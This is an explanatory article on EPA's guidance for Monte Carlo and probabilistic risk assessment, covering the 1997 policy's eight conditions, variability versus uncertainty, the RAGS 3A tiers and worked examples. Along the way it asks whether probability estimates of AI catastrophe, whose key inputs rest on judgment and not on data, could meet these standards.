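# EPA's Monte Carlo and probabilistic risk assessment guidance, and whether AI catastrophe estimates could meet it

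## What EPA's Monte Carlo guidance covers and the terms it uses

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses the term "risk assessment" for an estimate of how much harm a pollutant could do to the people or wildlife exposed to it. Traditionally, the assessor enters a single number, called a point estimate, for each quantity in the calculation and gets another point estimate as the result. In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the assessor replaces at least one of the inputs with a probability distribution, meaning a range of values with a probability for each part of the range, so the result is also a distribution. The most common method is Monte Carlo analysis, in which a computer draws random values from the distributions thousands of times and collects the results. The technique dates from the 1940s, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used it at Los Alamos in the early stages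 of the hydrogen bomb project. Pollution risk assessors adopted it much later, after desktop computers had cut the calculation time from days to minutes.

EPA developed its guidance on probabilistic risk assessment over about two decades. In May 1996 its Risk Assessment Forum, an in-house body that seeks scientific consensus on methods, held a workshop for practitioners from inside and outside the agency. EPA's *Summary Report for the Workshop on Monte Carlo Analysis* (1996) summarizes the discussions. A technical panel drew on the workshop's recommendations to write the sixteen principles of good practice in EPA's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997), published in March 1997. Under EPA's *Policy for Use of Probabilistic Analysis in Risk Assessment* (1997), issued on 15 May 1997, the agency considers probabilistic assessments on the same footing as others if they meet eight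 conditions. In December 2001 the agency's hazardous waste program added Volume III, Part A of EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (2001), or RAGS 3A, which lays out a three-tier process, from point estimates to advanced probabilistic methods. In July 2014 the Forum published EPA's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Case Studies* (2014), a white paper with sixteen case studies, to encourage wider use of these methods. None of these documents is a regulation, though EPA still had the 1997 policy on its website in August 2025.

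### The risk equation

Superfund is the federal program, dating from a 1980 law, for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. Suppose that people near such a site drink from a contaminated well. The assessor first works out a dose, the amount of the chemical a person takes in per kilogram of body weight per day, and then multiplies it by a toxicity factor:

Dose = (C × IR × EF × ED) / (BW × AT)

Cancer risk = Dose × CSF

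The table defines each symbol and gives a value to try. The concentration and slope factor are invented. The other values are EPA's usual ones for an adult who drinks groundwater.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| C | concentration in the water | 0.001 mg per litre |
| IR | intake of water | 2 litres per day |
| EF | exposure frequency | 350 days per year |
| ED | exposure duration | 30 years |
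| BW | body weight | 70 kg |
| AT | averaging time: 70 years, in days | 25,550 days |
| CSF | cancer slope factor, the risk per unit of dose | 0.1 per mg/kg-day |

The dose comes to about 0.0000117 mg/kg-day and the risk to 1.2 in a million. This risk is the extra chance of cancer over a lifetime, so the equation averages thirty years of drinking over seventy years of life. For illnesses other than cancer, the assessor instead divides the dose by a reference dose, and a ratio above 1 is usually cause for concern.

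The calculation combines high-end values (two litres a day, 350 days a year and thirty years at the same address) with an average body weight of 70 kg. EPA uses this mixture to estimate the reasonable maximum exposure (RME), the highest exposure reasonably expected at a site, which is generally the basis for Superfund decisions. But a point estimate does not show where it falls in the distribution of risk among the people exposed. EPA acknowledges in RAGS 3A that it could be at the 90th percentile, at the 99.9th, or somewhere else. A site manager given a risk of 1.2 in a million therefore cannot tell whether one resident in ten faces a higher risk, or one in a thousand.

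### From single numbers to a distribution

Monte Carlo analysis uses the same equation but replaces some of the inputs, such as water intake and body weight, with distributions. The computer draws one value from each distribution, calculates and stores the risk, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The first draw might be someone who drinks 2 litres a day and weighs 65 kg. With the other values in the table unchanged, that person's risk is 1.3 in a million. The second might drink 1 litre a day and weigh 72 kg, for a risk of 0.6 in a million. EPA suggests picturing each draw as an individual and the whole run as a population, but cautions that these individuals are virtual and don't correspond to anyone at the site. The simplest version treats the inputs as unrelated. If they are related, as body weight and skin area are, the assessor has to include that relationship in the model.

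The 1997 policy does not cover dose-response for human health (how much illness a given dose causes) because EPA first wanted more study of probabilistic methods in that area. RAGS 3A discourages developing dose-response distributions for individual sites. For people, the guidance therefore applies to exposure, and every value in the resulting distribution is multiplied by the same fixed slope factor. Ecological assessments may use distributions for toxicity as well.

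Two kinds of graph display an input or a result. The first is the density curve, which has the possible values along the bottom and is highest where they are most concentrated. The probability of falling between two values is the area under the curve between them, not the curve's height. In RAGS 3A's hypothetical survey of how much water adults drink, the curve peaks a little above 1 litre a day and trails off to the right. Fifteen percent of the area is to the left of 1 litre and 95% is to the left of 2 litres, so about 80% of these adults drink between 1 and 2 litres. Two litres is the 95th percentile, meaning that 95% of them drink that much or less.

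This curve is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the intake follows the ordinary bell curve. Its median, here 1.31 litres, and its geometric standard deviation, here 1.30, define the curve. The geometric standard deviation is the factor by which intake rises or falls with each step away from the median. The 95th percentile is always 1.645 steps above the median, which here is 1.31 × 1.30^1.645, or about 2.0 litres. Lognormal curves are common in this work because the risk equation multiplies and divides its inputs, and the product of many varying quantities tends towards a lognormal shape, with a long tail on the high side.

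The second graph, the cumulative curve, adds up the density from left to right, so it climbs from 0 to 1 and anyone can take percentiles straight off it. In another hypothetical case EPA gives these results for cancer risk:

| Percentile | Risk, per million |
|---|---|
| 50th | 0.41 |
| 90th | 0.92 |
| 95th | 1.2 |
| 99th | 1.8 |

If the level of concern is one in a million, this site passes at the 90th percentile and fails at the 95th. The simulation does not determine which percentile to use. The density curve shows the shape of a distribution and its most likely values more clearly, so the 1997 principles call for both graphs, one above the other on the same horizontal scale.

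### Variability and uncertainty

A distribution can represent variability or uncertainty. Variability is real difference among people, places or times, while uncertainty is lack of knowledge about a quantity or about the model itself. EPA uses drinking water as an example. Different people certainly drink different amounts (variability), but an assessor may be unsure how much those amounts differ (uncertainty). A bigger survey can reduce the uncertainty and will describe the variability better, but it will not reduce the variability.

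Besides its hypothetical curve for adults, RAGS 3A has a lognormal curve for daily tap water intake in the general US population, with a median of about 0.95 litres and a much wider spread. Roughly 85% of people drink more than 1 litre a day on the adult curve, compared with fewer than half on the general one. The 95th percentiles are 2.0 litres on the adult curve and 2.5 on the general one, and the 99th percentiles are 2.4 and 3.6. EPA's default of 2 litres a day is therefore at about the 95th percentile of the adult curve and the 90th of the general one. The comparison is not quite fair, because the adult curve is made up and the general one isn't limited to adults. Still, an assessor with no survey of local residents might have to choose between curves that differ about this much, and the choice matters most in the upper tail, where the decision is usually made.

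EPA distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty is about the value of an input, such as an average soil concentration estimated from a few samples. Model uncertainty is about the equation, which may omit a variable or ignore a relation between two variables. Scenario uncertainty is about the situation being assessed, since the assessor may have missed a route of exposure or picked the wrong population. Monte Carlo analysis handles parameter uncertainty most easily. A probabilistic assessment uses the same equations as a point estimate, so putting distributions on the inputs doesn't correct a wrong equation. For model uncertainty, EPA advises running the competing models and comparing the results.

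EPA advises against input distributions that blend variability and uncertainty into a single result, because the same number could then describe two different situations. Suppose an assessment reports a 10% probability that risk exceeds one in a million. If the distribution describes variability, one resident in ten faces a risk above that level. If it describes uncertainty about a risk that all the residents share, there is a 10% chance that everyone's risk is above that level and a 90% chance that no one's is. A manager might well treat these two cases differently.

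The more demanding alternative is a two-dimensional Monte Carlo analysis. The computer usually starts by drawing one possible set of facts, such as one candidate for the true spread of water intake, and runs a whole simulated population through the equation on that assumption. It then repeats this with other sets of facts, producing a cumulative curve for each. In EPA's example, an assessor can then report a best estimate that 10% of people face a risk above one in a million, with 95% confidence that the true share is no more than 20%. The 10% and 20% reflect how risk varies among people, while the 95% reflects the assessor's uncertainty about the facts.

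### Two views of probability

That last distinction raises an older question about what a probability is, and the glossary of EPA's 1997 principles gives two answers under "Bayesian." In the frequentist or classical view, the probability of an event is how often it occurs in a long sequence of identical and independent trials. In the Bayesian or subjective view, it is how strongly a particular person believes the event will happen, given what that person knows.

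The share of adults who drink more than 2 litres a day fits the frequentist view of probability, because one can repeatedly pick adults at random and count those who do. A frequentist can also accept a statement that one is 95% sure about that share if the 95% comes from sampling theory. Often, though, it comes from someone's judgment of which published studies are plausible. RAGS 3A calls the range in such cases a credible interval, to distinguish it from a statistical confidence interval.

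EPA takes neither side and leaves the choice to the available data and to how much subjectivity seems appropriate. It notes that directly representative and complete data sets are rare in exposure assessment, and it calls inferences made without them "inherently subjective". This is about ordinary pollution work, such as using a national food survey to estimate what people eat near one site. So the guidance does not assume that good assessments are free of judgment. It also does not require much data at the outset. EPA says in RAGS 3A that assessors who worry they have too little information to specify a distribution can usually run a preliminary simulation if they have a central value and an upper bound for each input, which is also enough for a meaningful point estimate.

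However, the May 1997 policy endorses probabilistic techniques only "given adequate supporting data and credible assumptions". Most of the inputs described so far are based on things a person could measure, such as litres of water, kilograms of body weight and years at one address. Even where the data are poor, they describe something like the quantity in question, and researchers can improve them.

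Several people have published models that put a probability on AI catastrophe, meaning harm from AI on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Like EPA's risk assessments, these models often multiply uncertain quantities together to estimate a risk. But there are no past AI catastrophes to survey, and no population of comparable worlds in which to count them. Almost all the spread in the resulting distributions is therefore uncertainty, and the probabilities are degrees of belief. EPA's documents allow for both, but in assessments that also have measurements. Can rules written for inputs with data be applied to AI catastrophe, where the decisive inputs have none?

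## The eight conditions a probabilistic assessment must meet

EPA's policy of 15 May 1997 requires a probabilistic assessment submitted to the agency to have "adequate supporting data and credible assumptions" and to meet eight conditions for acceptance. In *Use of Probabilistic Techniques (Including Monte Carlo Analysis) in Risk Assessment*, Hansen (1997), the deputy administrator who signed the policy, called the conditions a baseline that an analysis must meet before the agency accepts it for further review. EPA can still disagree with the result of an assessment that meets all eight.

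The table lists the conditions in order, and the third column gives the guiding principles that EPA links to each one. EPA does not list grounds for rejection, so those in the last column are inferred from the wording of the conditions and principles.

| Condition | What the assessor files | Principles | Probable failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and scope | The questions, well-defined endpoints, and a discussion of any highly exposed or susceptible groups, such as children | None named | The endpoint is vague, or a susceptible group gets no discussion |
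| 2. Methods | All models, data and important assumptions, the names of the software, and how well the data represent the population | 4, 5, 6, 11 | An outsider cannot reproduce the results |
| 3. Sensitivity | Results of sensitivity analyses, with distributions for the inputs that matter | 1, 2 | An important input stays fixed for no stated reason |
| 4. Dependence | Whether inputs are moderately or strongly related, how the model allows for it, and the effect on the result | 1, 14 | The model treats related inputs as independent |
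| 5. Distributions | Tables and graphs for every input and output, reasons for each choice, and variability separated from uncertainty where possible | 3, 7, 8, 10, 12, 13 | A distribution appears without a justification |
| 6. Numerical stability | How far the centre and upper tail of the result move as the simulation gets longer | 9 | The report covers the mean and omits the tail |
| 7. Point estimates | The conventional calculation, if possible, and an explanation of any difference | 15 | The two results differ and nobody explains why |
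| 8. Toxicity values | Exposure estimates that match the assumptions inside the toxicity values | None named | The calculation counts an exposure assumption twice |

The third column includes all sixteen principles except Principle 16, which recommends briefing materials at several levels of detail for different audiences. EPA names no principle for condition 1, although elsewhere in the same document it calls a clear statement of purpose the critical first step in any exposure assessment.

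Condition 5 is based on more principles than any other condition. Under Principle 12, the assessor says whether each input distribution mainly represents variability, uncertainty or a mixture, and discusses how well the chosen curve fits the data. According to Principle 10, nobody can account for every source of uncertainty, but the assessor has to disclose which sources the analysis leaves out. A ranking in words may be acceptable where there are no objective measures.

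A New Jersey case illustrates the reason for condition 7. *Monte Carlo Simulation in Environmental Risk Assessment* (Poulter 1998) takes the case from earlier work by Burmaster and Harris. The state's environmental department used high-end values for three exposure factors and estimated the cancer risk from swallowing soil contaminated with chloroform at 8.3 in a million. A Monte Carlo simulation put the 95th percentile at 0.95 in a million. If the level of concern is one in a million, the soil fails on the first figure but passes on the second. Poulter attributes gaps like this to multiplying several high-end values together. In Principle 15, EPA gives a slightly different explanation, that a major gap usually means the data or methods have changed. The assessor has to work out which explanation applies and report both figures, because a manager who sees only the distribution won't know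 that the usual method gives almost nine times the risk.

Condition 8 deals with toxicity values that already contain an exposure assumption. Suppose a value gives the cancer risk for each mg/litre of a chemical in drinking water, for a 70 kg adult who drinks 2 litres a day for life. With the slope factor of 0.1 from the earlier example, that value is 0.1 × 2 / 70, or about 0.0029 per mg/litre. An assessor who varies water intake in the simulation and then applies this value has counted intake twice, once as the simulated amount and once as the 2 litres inside the toxicity value.

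Poulter describes the conditions as mostly requirements to explain the data, assumptions and methods in full, which seems right. Under condition 6, for example, the assessor must present and discuss the stability of the tail, but EPA sets no limit on how much the 95th percentile may move. Conditions 4 and 8 go further and require the assessor to get something right in the calculation itself.

### Earlier rules for Monte Carlo work

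Much of EPA's list had a precedent in Burmaster and Anderson's *Principles of Good Practice for the Use of Monte Carlo Techniques* (1994), which proposed fourteen principles for people who carry out or review these assessments. Poulter notes a strong resemblance between these principles and EPA's conditions. One of Burmaster and Anderson's aims was to make assessors distinguish assumptions from data explicitly. They did not claim that their list was complete, and they hoped it would evolve with practice. According to Poulter, it had no principle on model uncertainty.

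EPA's Region 3 office, which covers the mid-Atlantic states, set stricter conditions in its 1994 guidance, *Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments*. The region accepted a simulation only if it had approved a workplan beforehand, and only for assessing risk to people. The simulation could include only exposure routes where the conventional point estimate already exceeded a cancer risk of one in a million, or a ratio of 1 for other illnesses, and only chemicals that contributed at least 1% of the total. The point estimate remained compulsory, and the simulation was an optional supplement.

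The region was cautious because software at the time could not separate variability from uncertainty, information on correlations was seldom available, and the tails of the result were very sensitive to the shapes of the input distributions. Still, it thought simulation was clearly better than discussing uncertainty only in words. At one of its Superfund sites, where solvents had reached household wells, a simulation of 5,000 runs placed the conventional risk estimate of about 1.1 in a thousand between the 95th and 99th percentiles. The region took this as a sign that the estimate was protective, as intended.

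The national policy was more permissive. It covered ecological assessments, required point estimates only "if possible", and did not mention prior approval. In 2001, EPA brought back part of the regional approach. It told the parties responsible for Superfund sites to submit a workplan before starting any probabilistic assessment, made a point estimate the first step, and warned that the probabilistic method is not appropriate for every site.

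### Expert judgment and missing data

The eight conditions do not mention expert judgment. Principle 6 covers it, allowing an assessor to turn judgment into an input distribution or use it to select several plausible scenarios and analyse each separately. In either case, the analyst should be "very explicit about its use". EPA links this principle to condition 2, so expert judgment falls under the conditions as something to document.

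Condition 5 requires a justification for every distribution, including those that come from judgment, but no condition covers how many experts the assessor consulted, how the assessor chose them or what questions they answered. An assessor who writes "I chose this range myself, for the following reasons" has arguably complied. Region 3 was much stricter, allowing professional judgment only as a last resort and only as a triangular or uniform distribution. Both are simple shapes defined by a lowest and a highest value, plus a most likely value for the triangle.

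The stronger restriction in the national policy is that data must be "adequate" and assumptions "credible". EPA defined neither term and set no minimum number of samples. In the summer of 1997, a technical panel began work on a framework for selecting input distributions and tried it on three exposure factors. The trial raised enough questions about how representative data need to be that EPA held a workshop in April 1998, with representativeness as one of its two subjects.

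An assessor with no measurements for any important input can still define the question (condition 1), vary the inputs to see which matter (condition 3) and lengthen the simulation until the tail settles (condition 6). Even a simulation of invented numbers can be stable, because stability concerns the arithmetic. For condition 4, Principle 14 allows the assessor to try a range of assumed relations between inputs when there are no data on those relations. Condition 7 needs only one value for each input, and condition 8 matters only if the calculation uses a toxicity value.

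Conditions 2 and 5 are harder to meet without data, because the assessor cannot discuss how representative the data are or test how well a distribution fits them. But the assessor can admit this and defend the distributions on other grounds. In an appendix to the principles, EPA describes rough ranges based on physical plausibility and distributions based on expert judgment as approaches to consider when representative data are lacking. On a literal reading, then, an assessment without data can meet all eight conditions.

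Whether it can also satisfy the proviso depends on what "adequate" means. The most natural reading is that judgment may fill some gaps in an assessment that otherwise has data. The policy lists data and assumptions separately, and the words "adequate supporting data" would be unnecessary if credible assumptions were enough by themselves. One could also argue that data are adequate if they suit the purpose, and that a rough screening study needs very few. The appendix partly supports this, since EPA would hardly have described distributions based on judgment if every input needed measurements. On the first reading, though, an AI catastrophe model in which judgment supplies every decisive input could meet the eight conditions and still fall outside the policy.

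### The exclusion of human dose-response

EPA meant the exclusion of human dose-response to be temporary, and assigned further research to its National Center for Environmental Assessment without setting a deadline. According to the policy, most human health assessors had so far used the methods only for exposure. In the meantime, an assessor could submit a distribution for a chemical's toxicity to trout under the eight conditions, but not for its toxicity to people.

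Dose-response is contested because the evidence often comes from animals given high doses, while people usually receive low ones. One of the two kinds of uncertainty Poulter identifies here comes from small samples and from fitting a curve to a few data points. Monte Carlo methods can handle this kind, and some commentators wanted EPA to allow it. Since EPA normally used a high-end value for toxicity, they expected the change to lower risk estimates further, which would affect how much cleanup EPA required.

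The second kind concerns the choice of model. In one model, every dose of a carcinogen adds some risk, while in another, doses below a threshold add none. A chemical probably works in one way or the other, but assessors who don't know the mechanism may have no evidence for choosing between them. Experts can give probabilities for each model, but nobody can check these by experiment.

Poulter objects to putting such probabilities into a single distribution because the result suggests an intermediate risk that neither model predicts. She compares this to asking four experts whether a compass needle points north or south. If they split evenly, a simulation might suggest that it points east. In a formaldehyde assessment that combined models this way, the 50th and 90th percentiles of risk were many orders of magnitude apart. For setting standards, the National Academy of Sciences had already recommended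 running a separate analysis for each model and reporting each result with the probability that the model is correct. It recommended blended distributions only for uses such as setting priorities.

The exclusion meant that EPA did not have to accept blended distributions before deciding how to treat them, but it also meant that the graph of results could look far more certain than the science. In the drinking-water example of the previous section, the risk was 1.2 in a million. Replacing the 2 litres a day with a distribution would spread that figure out, perhaps by a factor of two or three either way. If the chemical has a threshold above the dose these residents receive, their true risk is zero. Even an assessment that met all eight conditions would leave that possibility out of the output distribution, because toxicity enters as a fixed number. An assessor with a good probabilistic estimate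 of toxicity had no set of conditions to follow and no assurance that EPA would consider the estimate on equal terms.

### Legal effect and review by the courts

Under the policy, using Monte Carlo analysis "shall not be cause, per se, for rejection" of an assessment. This protects the method but gives submitters little they can enforce. EPA says the policy and principles create no legal rights, obligations or binding norm, and the agency generally keeps its discretion over how to assess risk in a particular case. Variations in how staff apply the policy are also not a legitimate reason to delay a decision. Hansen's "baseline" is therefore best understood as an instruction to EPA's own staff.

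Other bodies could still adopt the policy. *Methods to Quantify Uncertainty in Human Health Risk Assessment* (Aurelius and Sassaman, 1998), a handbook for managers of contaminated Air Force sites, included the policy in an appendix along with the principles and the Region 3 guidance.

Poulter expected few successful lawsuits over Monte Carlo analysis. Courts usually cannot review guidance itself, so a challenger has to wait until an agency applies the method in a specific case. The wait is longer at Superfund sites, because a court can usually review the choice of cleanup only after the work is done. Judges also tend to defer to agencies on technical questions.

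She did find some weak points, two of which correspond closely to the conditions. The first is poor documentation, the subject of condition 2. The Interior Board of Land Appeals, a tribunal inside the US Department of the Interior, heard several disputes over Monte Carlo valuations of oil and gas leases. In 1983 it set aside the rejection of a bid because the government had referred to a simulation without explaining it. It generally upheld valuations whose inputs and assumptions were properly disclosed, as in a 1987 case.

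The second is a model that combines facts that do not occur together, which fails condition 4. One critic argued that EPA's simulation of landfills had produced sites with the soil of Phoenix, the rainfall of Seattle and the population density of Newark. EPA replied that its model checked for impossible combinations, but the critic found this explanation inadequate. Poulter thought courts might well reject such a model if the facts were clear. In 1994 a federal appeals court had rejected an EPA estimate for selenium that assumed children would have daily contact with places such as highway medians.

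Fully disclosing uncertainty also carries a legal risk. In 1983 another appeals court struck down a federal ban on urea-formaldehyde foam insulation. The evidence of cancer came from a single animal study, and the agency had presented the risk as a range from zero to 51 in a million. The court said that a precise estimate requires precise data. Poulter worried that a judge faced with a costly rule and a wide distribution may decide that the agency needs firmer grounds. If so, an agency that follows the conditions could be easier to challenge than one that publishes a single number. But she also thought that in many cases the fuller analysis would strengthen the scientific basis for a decision.

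Uncertainty or a lack of data can help environmental groups and agencies as well as industry. In 1988 a court ruled that the Sierra Club, an environmental group, should have been allowed to intervene in a nuclear licensing case. The group relied on a probabilistic study that found low risks for certain accidents but described its estimates as "quite uncertain". When an industry group argued in 1993 that EPA should have used Monte Carlo analysis for the breakdown of chloroform in groundwater, the court appeared to accept EPA's answer that it lacked the data.

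Judges have more room to review questions of policy, such as which person a rule should protect and at which percentile, than questions of science. Even on policy, Poulter expected courts to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision. The Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so that part of her 1998 analysis is out of date.

She worried most about the people who live near the sites. Condition 2 requires the models, data and assumptions to be documented, but checking them takes time and expertise. Companies can usually pay for both. A community group near a Superfund site could apply for a federal grant, then capped at $50,000, to hire a technical adviser.

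## Deciding whether to go beyond a point estimate

A risk assessment can be acceptable without any probability distributions. EPA's 1997 policy did not recommend probabilistic analysis for every site, and RAGS 3A, which was still on EPA's website in September 2025, gives a procedure for deciding when to use it. The procedure has three levels of analysis, called tiers. The assessor starts with point estimates and moves to a more complicated method only if the new result might change what the site manager does.

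| Tier | Method | Variability among people | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Point estimates | An average and a high-end estimate | Mostly a discussion in words |
| 2 | One-dimensional Monte Carlo | A full distribution of risk | A few repeat runs with different assumptions |
| 3 | Two-dimensional Monte Carlo and other advanced methods | A full distribution of risk | A range around each percentile |

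A one-dimensional analysis has distributions for variability or for uncertainty, but not for both. In Tier 2 they usually represent variability.

### Planning the work

Every assessment begins with problem formulation. The remedial project manager, the official in charge of the site, meets with the risk assessor and others to decide who could be exposed, to which chemicals and by what route, and which harms to measure. They then plan the sampling. EPA wants residents, tribes, state agencies and companies that may have to pay for the cleanup to take part, partly because they may know where to find local data.

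Anyone planning a probabilistic assessment also needs an approved workplan, and EPA tells its regional offices generally not to accept an assessment without one. The plan summarizes the point estimates, explains what a probabilistic analysis would add and discusses whether the environmental samples are good enough. It also proposes a source for each distribution and identifies the software, including its version and random number generator. Anyone moving up a tier has to revise the plan. A company doing its own assessment gives EPA its code or spreadsheets during the work so that the agency can check the results.

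The agency says it approves the plan first because a probabilistic assessment takes time and effort. Advance approval should also make it harder for an assessor to try several distributions and keep the one that gives the most convenient answer.

### Tier 1: average and high-end estimates

Suppose that a chemical from a hazardous waste site has reached a lake where local people fish. The risk equation is the one used earlier for well water, with fish in place of water:

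Cancer risk = (CSF × C × IR × ED) / (BW × AT)

All the values below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| CSF | cancer slope factor | 2 per mg/kg-day |
| C | concentration in the fish | 0.5 mg per kg |
| IR | intake of fish, averaged over the year | lognormal, median 0.008 kg per day, log standard deviation 1.0 |
| ED | years of eating fish from the lake | lognormal, median 9 years, log standard deviation 0.8 |
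| BW | body weight | 80 kg |
| AT | averaging time | 70 years |

The log standard deviation is the standard deviation of the quantity's natural logarithm. Raising e to that power gives the geometric standard deviation, which is about 2.7 for fish intake and 2.2 for duration. Both vary far more than the water intakes in the first section. The median angler eats 8 grams of fish a day, or about 3 kg a year.

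In Tier 1 the assessor calculates one risk estimate for a typical person and another for a highly exposed one. With both inputs at their medians, the risk is 1.3 in 100,000. With both at their 95th percentiles (41 grams a day and 34 years), it is 25 in 100,000, about nineteen times as high. EPA treats this gap as a first indication of how much exposure varies.

The assessor then takes the results to the manager, who decides whether they are enough to act on. This is the first decision point, and there is another after each tier. EPA gives two tests:

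- How does the risk compare with the level of concern?
- How much confidence does the estimate deserve?

Superfund's main regulation, the National Contingency Plan, gives a cancer risk range of one in a million to one in 10,000. When confidence is high, the manager can decide on no further action if the risk is clearly below the level of concern, or go on to choose a cleanup if it is clearly above. A breach of a national standard, such as a limit for drinking water, can also justify a cleanup. The decision is difficult when the risk is inside the range and confidence is low.

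If the level of concern for the lake is one in 10,000, the typical estimate is about an eighth of that level and the high estimate is two and a half times that level. The manager cannot learn from Tier 1 how many anglers resemble the high case, so the two estimates are not enough to base a decision on.

Point estimates could have settled the decision if the concentration in the fish had been lower or higher. At 0.05 mg/kg, the high estimate would be only 2.5 in 100,000. At 5 mg/kg, the typical estimate would be 1.3 in 10,000, so more than half the anglers would be above the level of concern. In both cases, a distribution would add detail but would probably not change the decision, provided that the fish samples and the equation are sound.

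If the Tier 1 result is inconclusive, the manager can collect more data and recalculate the point estimates as many times as seems worthwhile, rather than going straight to Tier 2.

### Tier 2: a distribution of risk

In Tier 2 the assessor uses the full distributions for intake and duration and leaves the other inputs fixed. The product of independent lognormal quantities is itself lognormal, so the assessor can use a formula instead of the simulation this would normally take. The median risk is still 1.3 in 100,000. The log standard deviation of risk is √(1.0² + 0.8²), or 1.28, and the 95th percentile is the median multiplied by e^(1.645 × 1.28).

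| Percentile | Risk, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 50th | 0.13 |
| 90th | 0.66 |
| 95th | 1.06 |
| 99th | 2.5 |
| 99.9th | 6.7 |

About 5.5% of the anglers have a risk above one in 10,000. The last row is somewhat suspect because a lognormal curve has no upper limit, and about one virtual angler in 200 eats fish from the lake for more than 70 years. EPA wants every draw to be a plausible combination of values, which may mean cutting off the ends of a distribution. The example keeps the ends so that the formulas stay exact.

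The two tests apply again, and EPA also asks where the point estimate falls on the distribution. The high estimate from Tier 1 is very close to the 99th percentile, within the range from the 90th to the 99.9th percentile that EPA regards as the high end of exposure. A point estimate outside that range would be a reason to check the inputs to both calculations.

Risk at the lake exceeds the limit by 6% at the 95th percentile, which EPA recommends as the starting point for decisions. Few managers would want to order or refuse an expensive cleanup on that margin without knowing how reliable the intake figures are. EPA's reasons for continuing beyond Tier 2 include a high-end risk close to the limit combined with low confidence, and uncertainty in several inputs at once.

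### How conservative inputs compound

The high estimate from Tier 1 used the 95th percentile of each input, but it is 2.3 times the 95th percentile of risk. One angler in twenty eats more than 41 grams of fish a day, and one in twenty eats fish from the lake for more than 34 years. If the two are unrelated, only one angler in 400 does both. More anglers than that, about one in a hundred, have a risk above the high estimate, because someone who eats much more than 41 grams a day can exceed it in fewer than 34 years.

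Each additional high-end input pushes the result further into the tail. For independent lognormal inputs that vary equally, with each one set at its 95th percentile, the result falls at these points:

| Inputs at their 95th percentile | Percentile of the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 |
| 2 | 99.0 |
| 3 | 99.8 |
| 4 | 99.95 |

With four such inputs, the point estimate is already outside the agency's high-end band. Poulter attributed the ninefold gap in the New Jersey chloroform case to this kind of multiplication. But the effect depends on the inputs being unrelated. If the people who ate the most fish were always the ones who fished there longest, the high estimate for the lake would be exactly the 95th percentile of risk.

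An actual estimate of the reasonable maximum exposure (RME) limits the problem by mixing high and average values. For the lake, combining a 95th-percentile intake with a median duration gives a risk of 0.67 in 10,000, the 90th percentile of risk. Combining a median intake with a 95th-percentile duration gives 0.48 in 10,000, the 85th percentile. Both estimates pass, although the original high estimate fails.

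Mixing average and high inputs does not guarantee a moderate result either. In an EPA worked example, a hypothetical 100-acre federal facility is about to become a wildlife refuge, and the assessor estimates the risk to a fishery biologist who will work on the five acres where a chemical spill contaminated the soil. The RME estimate combines average values for body weight and skin area with high values for soil intake and years on the job, yet it still falls at the 99th percentile.

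### What the extra work changed at the refuge

The rest of that example shows the decision points in use, again with one in 10,000 as the level of concern. An ornithologist who will work on the other 95 acres has a Tier 1 risk of 0.66 in 10,000, so the assessment of that area stops there. The biologist's estimate is 2.4 in 10,000, so the assessor goes on to Tier 2, using published figures for how long people stay in similar jobs, and gets a 95th percentile risk of 1.6 in 10,000.

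EPA considers this close enough to the limit to justify more work. The 20 people surveyed stay in their jobs for 14 years on average, compared with 11.7 in the published figures, and the 95th percentile rises to 2.1 in 10,000. The manager and the other parties then agree to remove the surface soil from the five acres and bring in clean fill.

The decision is the same one that Tier 1 indicated. Even in the first simulation, the 90th percentile was 1.3 in 10,000, so the whole high-end band was above the limit. The survey was still reasonable to pay for, because nobody knew beforehand what it would find, and much shorter careers could have reversed the result.

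More soil samples might have been a better use of money. EPA generally represents soil concentration by an upper confidence limit on the average, because a small set of samples may understate the true average. At the refuge this limit is 8,444 mg/kg, while the average of the fifteen samples from the spill area is 2,372 mg/kg. One sample, at 21,296 mg/kg, accounts for 60% of the fifteen samples' total. Risk is proportional to concentration, so using the sample average instead of the limit would lower the final 95th percentile of risk to about 0.6 in 10,000, and the area would pass.

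The upper limit is a sensible precaution with so few samples, but using it kept the number with the most influence on the decision fixed through both simulations. EPA says that at the vast majority of sites, concentration data are easier to obtain than data on any other exposure variable.

### Tier 3: uncertainty around the distribution

The Tier 2 result for the lake treats the median intake of 8 grams a day as known. Suppose instead that the 8-gram figure comes from a survey of anglers in another state. The assessor thinks the local median is probably similar and represents the uncertainty about it with a second lognormal distribution, which has a log standard deviation of 0.5. This gives a 90% chance that the true median is between 3.5 and 18 grams a day.

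In the two-dimensional analysis described earlier, an outer loop would draw a possible median, say 12 grams, and an inner loop would use it to simulate the anglers' risk, giving a 95th percentile of 1.6 in 10,000. The next draw might be 5 grams, which gives a 95th percentile of 0.66 in 10,000. In an EPA example, the outer loop runs 1,000 times with 5,000 inner-loop draws each time, for a total of five million draws per input.

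For the lake, the formula again replaces the simulation. Dividing and multiplying the Tier 2 figure of 1.06 in 10,000 by e^(1.645 × 0.5) gives a 90% interval of 0.46 to 2.4 in 10,000 for the 95th percentile. The same analysis can also give a range for the share of anglers whose risk is above one in 10,000. The best estimate is still 5.5%, with a 90% interval of about 1% to 17%.

Putting all three distributions into one simulation would blend variability with uncertainty, which EPA advises against. The 95th percentile would then be 1.23 in 10,000, which looks like a small correction to Tier 2. That figure would hide the possibility that the lake's risk is either well within the limit or well over it, depending on a fact that nobody has checked.

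A two-dimensional analysis is not always necessary. When only one or two quantities are in doubt, EPA prefers several one-dimensional runs, which are easier to carry out and explain. It compares the two approaches for people who swallow contaminated soil. Three studies put the high-end amount at 50, 100 and 200 mg a day, and the longest plausible exposure is somewhere between 26 and 40 years. Three one-dimensional runs, with both values low, both in the middle and both high, put the 95th percentile of risk between 0.7 and 3.5 in 100,000. A two-dimensional analysis gives a similar range, a 90% interval from 0.91 to 3.1 in 100,000, whereas the one-dimensional runs attach no probability to theirs.

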